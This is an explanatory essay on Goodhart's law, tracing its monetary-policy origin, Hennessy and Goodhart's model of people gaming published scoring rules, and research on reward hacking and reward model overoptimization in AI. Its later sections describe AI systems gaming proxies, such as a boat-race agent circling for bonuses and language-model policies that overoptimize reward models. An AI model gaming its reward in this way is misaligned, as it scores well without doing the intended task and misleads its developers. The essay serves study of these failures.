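# Christopher Hennessy's analysis of Goodhart's law and its bearing on proxy optimization in AI alignment

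## Goodhart's law and how Hennessy came to it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to education, public spending, lending and artificial intelligence. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, the law refers to the worry that a system trained to score well on a measurable stand-in for a goal may do so without achieving the goal.

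Christopher Hennessy, a professor of finance at London Business School, studies a similar failure involving people instead of AI systems. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), he and Charles Goodhart, after whom the law is named, present a mathematical model in which people can alter, at a cost, the data that a machine-learned rule uses to make predictions about them. The model combines penalized regression, a standard statistical tool, with an old argument in economics about why forecasts fail when policy changes.

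### The equation that broke

Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the law began with an equation that stopped working. At the end of the 1960s, the Bank of England asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much the public would want to hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. If so, the Bank could steer the money supply with interest rates alone and stop rationing credit through direct controls. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship for both M1, a narrow definition of money, and £M3, a broad one that also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting the controls and announced the new regime in 1971.

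Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the £M3 equation broke down after a couple of years of use. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thinks the change of regime caused much of the breakdown, because it encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, so much better that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The M1 equation kept working. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

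The original law rests entirely on that last pattern, which appeared in one kind of equation, in a handful of countries, over a few turbulent years. Goodhart himself calls the law a "jocular footnote". According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, it first appeared in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", his paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote there, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

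Most people know Goodhart's law in a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace this sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997, following Keith Hoskin. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* is about the auditing of British universities.

People treat Goodhart's law and Strathern's popular version of it as interchangeable, but Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between quantities, such as money and income, while Strathern's is about a single measure. A relationship can break down even if everyone counts both quantities correctly. The popular version also suggests someone manipulating the numbers, as in the (perhaps apocryphal) Soviet cartoon that Hood and Piotrowska describe, where a nail factory meets a target set in tons by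 making one gigantic nail. They point out that the word "gaming" does not appear in Goodhart's original. On his account, the British banks of 1972 were pursuing customers, and the Bank of England's equation could fail even if they deceived no one. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", a hedge missing from the popular version and from his own 1997 restatement.

Hennessy and Goodhart start from the 1975 wording of the law, whereas alignment researchers often start from the popular version. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi do so in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a workshop paper that describes recent attempts to distinguish cases where optimizing a proxy helps the intended goal from cases where it does harm.

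### Proxies and the rules that produce them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal they care about. For example, a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. Nobody can observe that on the day of the application, so the lender uses a credit score, because in the past people with high scores mostly did repay. Once applicants learn what raises the score, some start paying their bills on time, which probably also raises their chance of repaying. Others shift a balance between cards for a week, or get a relative to add them to an old account in good standing, which raises their scores without improving their finances. If enough applicants do this, a given score becomes a less reliable predictor of repayment.

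Lenders cannot easily keep their scoring formulas secret. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy (2024) quote the scoring company Fair Isaac on the demand in regulated markets for models in which the effect of each variable is traceable and clearly explained. They also quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who fears that people now work so hard on their scores that the scores are less informative than they used to be. His concern is an expert opinion rather than a measurement, but they also cite somewhat firmer evidence from two studies that document companies managing their reported earnings before selling bonds.

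Behind such a score there is usually a prediction rule, and the simplest kind comes from linear regression. The statistician collects past cases in which the outcome is known, along with a set of inputs, or covariates, for each case. The rule is a weighted sum. An invented example:

predicted percentage of the loan repaid = 60 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment gets 60 + 20 − 8 = 72. The 60 is the intercept, which is the prediction when every covariate is zero. The 0.5 and the −8 are slopes, which give the change in the prediction when their covariate rises by one unit. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, picks the intercept and slopes that minimize the sum of squared errors on the past cases.

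This goes wrong when there are many covariates and few cases. Give least squares two hundred facts about each of a hundred and fifty borrowers and it can usually fit the past perfectly, accidents included, and then predict badly for the next borrower. Statisticians call this overfitting. Penalized regression is one remedy. It minimizes the squared errors plus a charge for large slopes, and the two common versions differ in the charge:

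- Ridge adds λ × (the sum of the squared slopes).
- Lasso adds λ × (the sum of the slopes' absolute values).

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is a single covariate, scaled so that its squared values add up to one, and no intercept. If least squares gives a slope of b, ridge gives b/(1 + λ), while lasso moves b toward zero by λ/2 and stops if it reaches zero. With λ = 1, a slope of 2 becomes 1 under ridge and 1.5 under lasso. A slope of 0.4 becomes 0.2 under ridge and exactly 0 under lasso, which is why people use lasso to drop covariates.

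Shrinking an estimate can reduce its expected error. Suppose the true slope is 1, and the least-squares estimate is right on average but has a variance of 1 across samples. Its expected squared error is then 1. Ridge with λ = 1 halves every estimate. The average estimate is now 0.5, and this bias of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the expected squared error. Halving the estimates also cuts their variance to 0.25, so the total is 0.5, half of what it was. With a true slope of 3, the same λ would increase the error, since the bias alone would contribute 2.25. The statistician therefore has to tune λ to the data.

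The usual way to tune λ assumes that next year's borrowers will fill in the form as last year's did. Hennessy and Goodhart drop that assumption and allow for the possibility that borrowers cheat.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas published a general argument against that assumption, which economists now call the Lucas critique. People's choices depend on the policy they face, so a regression on past data describes how they behaved under the old policy. When the policy changes, they choose differently and the coefficients change too, so a forecast that holds the coefficients fixed will be wrong. In the passage that Marcellino and Salmon quote, Lucas concludes that any change in policy "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

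The classic case, which Ljungqvist gives in *Lucas Critique* (2018), is the Phillips curve, a regression of inflation on unemployment. In past data, low unemployment went with high inflation. But if a government tries to use this relationship to raise employment by tolerating higher inflation, the relationship changes once workers and firms come to expect that inflation and build it into wages and prices.

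The Lucas critique is closely related to Goodhart's law, and Goodhart points to Lucas for the law's serious analytical side. Goodhart had noticed that regularities broke down, and Lucas explained why they should. The law may still be broader than the critique. Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads like a reprint of an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart, adds that the authorities also have an incentive to show success once they have set a target, and so may overlook manipulation that they can see perfectly well.

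The standard alternative is for the forecaster to build a structural model, which Hennessy and Goodhart define as one that is "explicit about preferences, technology, and information sets". They take this definition from Fernández-Villaverde's *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* (2021). In the credit example, a plain regression captures only the correlation between reported income and repayment. A structural model would also include what a borrower gains from a cheaper loan, what it costs to overstate income, and what the borrower and lender can each observe. The forecaster can then work out how much overstatement a new scoring rule would provoke, even if no lender has ever tried that rule. These assumptions have to be roughly true, because an error in one of them, such as the cost of overstating income, carries over into the forecast.

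### From corporate finance to Goodhart

Hennessy spent most of his career on models of this kind before he wrote about machine learning. He took his doctorate at Princeton in 2001, taught at Berkeley, and in 2008 moved to London Business School, where he now chairs the finance faculty. The school's profile, *Christopher Hennessy*, lists his fields as information economics, debt, tax planning, financing dynamics and credit risk.

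His best-known early papers are in corporate finance. One of them, *How Costly is External Financing? Evidence from a Structural Estimation* (2007), written with Toni Whited, won one of his three Brattle Prizes. In structural estimation, an economist models a firm that invests and borrows as well as it can, given certain costs, and then searches for the costs at which the model firm behaves like the firms in the data. Economists can then use those costs to study how firms would act under a tax system that does not exist yet.

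From 2019, several of Hennessy's titles concern natural experiments. These are events, such as a tax reform that affects some firms and not others, that researchers treat as if someone had assigned firms to the two groups at random. A good natural experiment shows what the reform did, but it may not show what the next reform will do. Lucas's point applies here too, since a firm that expects a tax cut to end next year will respond differently from one that expects it to last. Examples of this work are *Beyond Random Assignment* (2019, with Ilya Strebulaev) and *Rational Expectations and the Paradox of Policy-Relevant Natural Experiments* (2020, with Gilles Chemla). The title of an invited 2014 essay, *Model Before Measurement*, could also describe the structural school's approach.

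The 2023 paper applies the Lucas critique to published scoring rules. Such a rule is a policy, and the people it scores change their behaviour in response. Fernández-Villaverde had listed the critique among three obstacles to machine learning, in a paper that favours simple legal rules. Hennessy and Goodhart use his remark about structural models as a method, and show that a statistician who knows the cost of manipulation can design the rule to allow for it in advance.

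Hennessy's July 2026 CV (London Business School, *Christopher A. Hennessy*) lists 24 publications, the last of which is the 2023 paper. None is about AI alignment, so any link between his model and that field has to come from someone else.

### Training against a reward model

The central alignment case in the comparison is the training of language models. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each output, given each prompt, after training.

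Developers want the policy to produce good answers, but a computer can't directly measure whether an answer is good, and people are too slow to grade millions of outputs. So the developers ask people to compare a limited number of answers, then use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Like the credit score, the reward model is a prediction rule learned from past data, and it is a proxy in the same sense. Training then adjusts the policy over many rounds to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

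Developers commonly add a KL penalty (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians), which charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the model it started as. Training then aims to maximize

average reward − k × average of log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability)

where the averages run over outputs that the policy produces and k sets the size of the charge. If the starting model gave some answer a probability of 2% and the policy now gives it 20%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm about 2.3. With k = 0.1 that answer carries a charge of 0.23 units of reward, and it has to outscore the alternatives by enough to cover the charge.

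Reward misspecification and reward hacking are easy to confuse. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward that a system trains on and what its designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the system's score without serving the intended goal. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives a well-known example from a simulated boat race, in which the trained agent drove in circles collecting bonuses and never completed the course. The reward was misspecified as soon as someone decided to reward collecting bonuses, but this would have stayed harmless if training had only produced policies that collected them on the way to the finish.

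## The economic position: manipulation has a price and can be corrected for

Hennessy and Goodhart start with a statistician who has historical data on people's covariates and outcomes. These people had no scoring rule to game, so their covariates are true. The statistician fits a penalized regression to the data and publishes the resulting scoring rule. Future agents read the rule, and each decides how far to move each covariate from its true value before reporting it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

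An agent wants a high prediction and has to pay for it. In the main version of the model, moving a covariate by an amount a costs

(c/γ) × |a|^γ

where c is positive and sets how expensive the covariate is to manipulate, and γ, which is greater than 1, sets how fast the cost climbs. With γ = 2, going twice as far costs four times as much. Each agent maximizes the predicted outcome minus these costs. Manipulation changes nothing else: a borrower who overstates her income is no more likely to repay.

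### What goes wrong with a naive rule

Take a covariate with a positive slope b. Raising it by a adds b × a to the prediction, and the agent keeps going until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The marginal cost is c × a^(γ−1), so she stops where b = c × a^(γ−1), which gives

a = (b/c)^(1/(γ−1))

If the slope is negative, she lowers the covariate by the amount the same formula gives for the slope's absolute value. The formula doesn't depend on the covariate's true value, so all agents with the same c shift it by the same amount.

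Suppose the statistician applies her old rule to the new data. Agents raise covariates with positive slopes and lower those with negative slopes, and both changes increase the prediction. The total increase is the Goodhart bias, the prediction error caused by agents manipulating covariates in response to the rule. With γ = 2, a is b/c, so each covariate contributes b²/c. If c is the same for all of them, the bias is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c, and ridge regression penalizes that same sum of squared slopes.

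The lasso penalty appears at the other extreme. As γ grows, the exponent 1/(γ−1) goes to zero, so a goes to 1 for any nonzero slope. Moves of less than one unit then cost almost nothing and moves of more than one unit become prohibitively costly, so everybody moves one unit. The bias is then the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

A statistician who tightens the penalty to avoid overfitting therefore also reduces Goodhart bias, although Hennessy and Goodhart call this only a rough method. It is even rougher when some covariates are easier to fake than others. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulate a case with two covariates where the better predictor costs an eighth as much to manipulate as the other. As the penalty rises, lasso drops the weaker predictor first and keeps the one that agents will manipulate.

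### Correcting the rule

If the statistician knows c and γ, she can do better than just shrinking the slopes. Suppose the historical data give an intercept of 10 and slopes of 2 and −1, with c = 4 for both covariates and γ = 2. Agents raise the first covariate by 2/4 = 0.5 and lower the second by 1/4 = 0.25. The bias is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 1.25. Each agent's manipulation cost is (4/2) × 0.5² + (4/2) × 0.25² = 0.625.

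Everyone's prediction is too high by the same 1.25, so the statistician lowers the intercept from 10 to 8.75 and keeps the slopes the same. An agent with true values of 3 and 1 should get 10 + 6 − 1 = 15. The agent reports 3.5 and 0.75, and the corrected rule gives 8.75 + 7 − 0.75 = 15. Hennessy and Goodhart call such a rule manipulation-proof because it gives the same prediction from manipulated data as the original rule gave from true data.

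The name is a little misleading, because the slopes have not changed, so agents have the same incentive to manipulate and do so exactly as much as before. If the agent in the example reported honestly, she would save 0.625 in costs but get a prediction of 13.75, which is 1.25 too low. So everyone bears the cost of manipulating, and nobody gets a better prediction than if all had been honest.

This correction works because everyone shifts by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart also consider costs that depend on the percentage change, which they think may be more realistic in cases such as financial statements. Overstating profits by a million is harder for a corner shop than for an airline. With γ = 2, an agent facing a slope b multiplies the true value by 1 + b/c. Agents with larger true values shift by more, so no single change to the intercept can undo the shifts.

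The statistician has to change the slope instead. She needs a posted slope s that gives the original slope b after manipulation:

s + s²/c = b

With b = 2 and c = 4, the solution is about 1.46. Agents inflate the covariate by a factor of about 1.37, and 1.46 × 1.37 is 2. (The equation has another root, about −5.46, at which agents would have to report negative values of a positive quantity.)

An original slope of −2 has no real solution. The statistician wants to penalize debt, for example, but a harsher penalty makes agents hide more of it. At a posted slope of −2, agents report only half their debt, so each unit of true debt subtracts only 1 point. A steeper or shallower posted slope weakens the effect. With c = 4, the rule therefore cannot reproduce any original slope below −1. Hennessy and Goodhart note that a solution may not exist, but they offer no substitute for these cases.

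They do offer a general recipe that avoids solving a new equation for every cost function:

1. Fix a set of candidate coefficients.
2. Alter the historical covariates as those people would have altered them if they had faced this rule.
3. Compare the predictions from the altered data with the known outcomes, and search for the coefficients that minimize the error plus the penalty.

The manipulation has to be recalculated for every candidate, since each one creates its own incentives. With absolute costs, the recipe gives the same lowered intercept as before. With percentage costs, Hennessy and Goodhart say that it gives their slope formula again, but this is exactly true only without a penalty. The recipe penalizes the posted slope, while the formula starts from a regression that penalized the original one. With a single covariate scaled as in the earlier ridge example, a least-squares slope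 of 2, λ = 1 and c = 4, the formula gives a posted slope of 0.83 and the recipe gives 1.04. The difference matters little for the argument, but anyone implementing the method would have to choose between the two.

### Who pays for the manipulation

Once the statistician can correct the bias, her predictions are as good as if she had seen the true data. She has no reason of her own to discourage manipulation, because the agents bear its cost. Hennessy and Goodhart compare her with a social planner who cares about both prediction error and manipulation costs. They prove that in ridge regression, when every agent has the same absolute cost function, the planner would choose a larger penalty than the statistician does.

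The statistician has already tuned λ to minimize her error, so raising it slightly reduces manipulation with almost no loss of accuracy. In the worked example, cutting both slopes by a fifth would reduce each agent's cost from 0.625 to 0.4. Whether the planner would want to go that far depends on how much weight she gives the agents' losses, which the model doesn't specify.

Statisticians average models to make predictions less erratic, and doing so can also reduce manipulation costs. Suppose one model has a slope of 2 on income and ignores savings, while another has a slope of 2 on savings and ignores income. With c = 4 and γ = 2, manipulation costs each agent 0.5 under either model, but 0.25 under their average, which has a slope of 1 on both covariates. Because the cost depends on the square of the slope, halving a slope divides the cost for that covariate by four, though agents now manipulate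 two covariates instead of one. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the cost always halves when two models have equal costs and no covariates in common. Averaging saves less when the models overlap, and nothing when they are identical. Lasso often produces models without shared covariates when data are sparse, while ridge practically never does.

### When agents differ

So far every agent has had the same costs. Suppose instead that half the agents have c = 2 and the other half cannot manipulate. The slope is 2 and γ = 2. Those who can manipulate raise the covariate by 1, and their predictions rise by 2. The average bias is 1, so the statistician lowers the intercept by 1. Now the manipulators' predictions are 1 too high and everyone else's are 1 too low. She cannot do better by moving the intercept again, because she cannot tell whether a reported 5 is a true 5 or a 4 raised by 1.

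Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this loss of information. They note that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis concerns manipulation that causes no such loss once the designer has accounted for it. When people differ in how easily they can game the data, Frankel and Kartik advise committing to a flatter rule, one that relies on the data less than seems warranted.

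To see why, suppose that in the example the true covariate has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to who can manipulate. The table gives the mean squared error for three posted slopes, excluding the ordinary noise in outcomes and with the intercept adjusted for each slope.

| How the statistician chooses the slope | Slope | Error from too flat a slope | Error from uneven manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
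| Keeps the historical slope | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimates on new data until the slope stops changing | 1.70 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Commits to the best slope in advance | 1.54 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

A slope of 1.70 is the best response to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. Lowering it also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik use this argument to support a lower slope, and they prove that it holds for the best slope overall as well as for small reductions. In their own illustration, the three slopes are 1, 0.7 and 0.6.

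Sticking to the posted slope is hard. After posting 1.54, the statistician could run a regression on the new data and get a slope of about 1.74, which would tempt her to raise the posted one. A lender with competitors might have to do the same, since rivals who used the data fully would have an advantage. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention.

Hennessy and Goodhart's method would also give 1.54 here if the statistician knew the mix of agents and left out the penalty. This would be the best available rule, but it would no longer be manipulation-proof. With several covariates, the statistician also has to decide which weights to cut. Ball (2019), in *Incentive-Compatible Prediction*, finds that the best score puts less weight on features that people game to different degrees.

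Differences between agents can also help the designer. If the people who find a covariate easy to raise are the ones the designer is looking for, their manipulation is a useful signal, and Björkegren and colleagues' method can put more weight on the manipulable behaviour.

Gamba and Hennessy reach a conclusion in their working paper on credit scoring that seems to be the opposite of Frankel and Kartik's. In one version of their model, each borrower can either raise a covariate by a fixed amount, at a private cost, or leave it alone. When the covariate is a strong enough predictor, the lender can do best by making the slope steeper, so that everybody manipulates.

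Suppose that agents can raise the covariate by 1, at a cost of 1 for half of them and 2.2 for the rest, and that the true slope is again 2. If the lender posts a slope of 2, only the first half manipulate, and the errors are plus or minus 1, as before. If the lender posts 2.3, everyone manipulates. The lender can then lower the intercept by 2.3 to cancel the common shift, leaving only the error from a slope that is 0.3 too steep. If the covariate has a variance of 1, the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.09.

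The two papers agree that the damage comes from differences in how much people manipulate. Frankel and Kartik reduce these differences by getting everyone to manipulate less, while Gamba and Hennessy sometimes do so by getting everyone to manipulate as much as possible. The second approach depends on manipulation having an upper limit. With quadratic costs there is no such limit, and a steeper slope makes people with low manipulation costs manipulate even more. In Gamba and Hennessy's numerical results for that case, the lender gains almost nothing by allowing for borrowers' responses in advance. Their approach also harms borrowers, whose average manipulation costs in the example rise from 0.5 to 1.6 so that the lender can make better predictions.

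In their credit model, borrowers would manipulate their scores to different degrees even if they all had the same costs. The lender sets interest rates to break even, so a better score saves a weak borrower much more than a strong one, and weak borrowers manipulate more. To get everyone to manipulate, the lender has to make it worthwhile for the strongest borrower, who has the least to gain.

### A field test in Kenya

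All of this assumes that the statistician knows what manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues measured it. Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants on how they use their phones, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. People do game these scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

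Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In some weeks the app paid a flat amount and recorded how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for a single behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. How much people changed each behaviour in response showed how costly it was to change.

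Texts were easier to manipulate than calls. The researchers estimated that paying a typical participant one cent per outgoing text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call would produce about two extra calls. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

The researchers then built pairs of rules to predict income, intelligence and other characteristics. One rule in each pair came from ordinary lasso. The other allowed for manipulation in much the same way as Hennessy and Goodhart's method, but with agents who differ from one another. For income, the adjusted rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they were high earners. Only some of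 them saw the formula.

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared, in dollars of payment) across all the characteristics.

| Condition | Lasso | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjusted rule was slightly worse than lasso when nobody had a reason to manipulate. When the formula was published, its error was 11% lower than lasso's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Publishing the lasso formula raised its error by 23%. The published adjusted formula had an error 9.3% above that of the secret lasso rule, so a lender who had to disclose its formula could avoid more than half of the increase in error by using the adjusted rule.

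This is good evidence that the approach can work on real people, although the phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so neither rule predicted much to begin with. The cost model also greatly overestimated the error of the published lasso rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted rules was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

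The researchers also tested the model without the unexplained differences in people's ability to manipulate. This version predicted the errors of published rules no better than assuming that nobody would manipulate. Hennessy and Goodhart's exact corrections leave out these differences. In this experiment at least, knowing the average cost of manipulation would not have been enough.

Measuring costs this way takes months and many small payments. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but they still improved the income rule. In the August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the predicted error of a published income rule is $3.88 with ordinary lasso, $3.64 with costs from the survey and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. The survey made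 no difference for intelligence.

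## The alignment position: optimizing a flawed proxy can defeat the goal

Optimizing a proxy can stop serving the goal even when nobody is gaming the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures of proxy optimization into four kinds, only one of which is gaming by another party.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In their set-up, a regulator (whoever sets the measure) has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts options whose M is above some threshold.

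Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and affects every inexact metric. In the simple model, M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. An option with a high M probably has both a high G and positive noise. If G and the noise are independent, average zero and have equal variances, options that score 4 have an average G of only 2. Choosing options with a higher M still raises G on average, but by less than the increase in M.

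Extremal Goodhart occurs when M and G are related differently at extreme values than in ordinary data. Sometimes the regulator's model was too simple. M equals G plus an error that depends on the situation, and the error is small only in the range of the data. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve fails this way outside that range. Sometimes the relationship changes, so that G = M + x up to some value of M and G = M + y beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a given reading then corresponds to more damage than the usual relationship would suggest.

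Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes instead of choosing among existing options. A teacher who wants pupils to learn, but simply raises their grades, changes the grades (M) without changing how much the pupils learn (G). The regulator can also act on a shared cause of M and G, or on a step between them. If the teacher drills general exam technique, scores on two different tests may both rise, but each becomes a poorer guide to the other.

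Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's.

### When an agent games the measure

In one group of adversarial cases, the agent acts first, knowing how the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant name their example of this after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is an irrelevant factor that raises the score. The agent selects on M_A = G_A × X, its own goal multiplied by X.

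Suppose a supplier draws up a shortlist from which a buyer will pick the highest-scoring item. Glossy packaging (X) raises the buyer's score, and the supplier cares about profit (G_A). The supplier shortlists items for which profit multiplied by gloss is high. The result is also high when both are very negative, but the buyer's scoring eliminates those items. The buyer ends up with glossy, profitable items, even though gloss and profit are unrelated in the full catalogue.

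The other adversarial cases are cobra effects, named after a (possibly untrue) story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The regulator offers an incentive, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes another cause of the metric, one that the regulator had not observed or that had always been constant. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects. For example, a recruiter whose pay depends on candidates' test scores will send the top scorers, some of whom were just lucky that day.

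The taxonomy predates Hennessy and Goodhart's model and does not classify it, but the model closely fits the normal cobra effect. A borrower's old goal is to avoid the cost of manipulation. Once the lender publishes a scoring rule, her goal becomes the old one plus her predicted outcome. Y is the amount of manipulation, which was zero for everyone in the historical data. She changes Y, which raises her score without affecting whether she will repay. Unusually, the lender knows about Y and the cost of changing it before publishing the rule.

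Hennessy and Goodhart's model leaves out the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. The regressional kind has noise in the metric, but their model puts the noise in the outcome, which equals a weighted sum of the true covariates plus noise. If the slopes are right and the lender has corrected for manipulation, borrowers with a prediction of 80 will repay 80 on average, however high the lender sets the cutoff. Errors in the estimated slopes can make the highest predictions too high, but this is ordinary overfitting and would happen without any manipulation. The regressional problem returns in the case Frankel and Kartik study, where some borrowers can inflate a covariate and others can't, because a high report then partly reflects skill at inflating.

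The extremal kind is missing because Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the same linear relationship generates outcomes in both the historical and future cohorts, whatever the covariates. Manipulation also changes only what people report, so their true circumstances stay within the range of the old data. Training an AI system changes the outputs themselves, so they may move outside the range of earlier data.

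### Unhackable proxies are rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that, for most purposes, every proxy can mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

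Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

This changes if the robot can randomize. Suppose it cleans the attic and the kitchen with 90% probability and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 0.9 from the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.8 in true reward. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 from the proxy and 1 in true reward. The worse plan gets the higher proxy score, so the pair is hackable.

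Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies leaves room to vary all the action probabilities slightly, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Outside those two cases, the rewards' weights differ in a way that lets some small change in behaviour raise one and lower the other. This remains true among only the policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Language models normally choose their words at random from learned probabilities, so the pessimistic result fits them better.

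Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts disagreements in both directions, including policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward. A proxy for washing dishes would be hackable because some policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though training is very unlikely to find that policy. A hackable proxy also doesn't have to lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

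Hennessy and Goodhart's manipulation-proof rule has a much easier standard to meet, since it has to hold up against only one, predictable response.

### How often the true reward falls

The theorem leaves open how often optimization does harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated worlds: grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each one, they drew a true reward and a second, random reward, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true one. They optimized each proxy harder and harder and tracked the true reward. The experiments yielded 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

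That figure shows that the pattern is common across quite different environments, but far from universal. It isn't an estimate of how often real reward functions fail, because it includes any fall, however small, and the researchers chose the mix of near and distant proxies.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward increases in a particular direction. Moving in the proxy's direction usually increases the true reward at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the true reward may then fall. They use this to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

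They also mention Hennessy and Goodhart in a single sentence, saying that the economic paper is about a machine learning model that evaluates an agent's actions, while their own is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The distinction is thin, since a reward model also evaluates an agent's actions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) draw a clearer one in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They treat the economic model as a case of evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to a finished model, and say that their own analysis has no adversarial player.

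### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

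The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the distance from the starting model that a KL penalty charges for. The curves that fitted best were:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. By d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early: it did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, though they suspected that this depended on their training settings.

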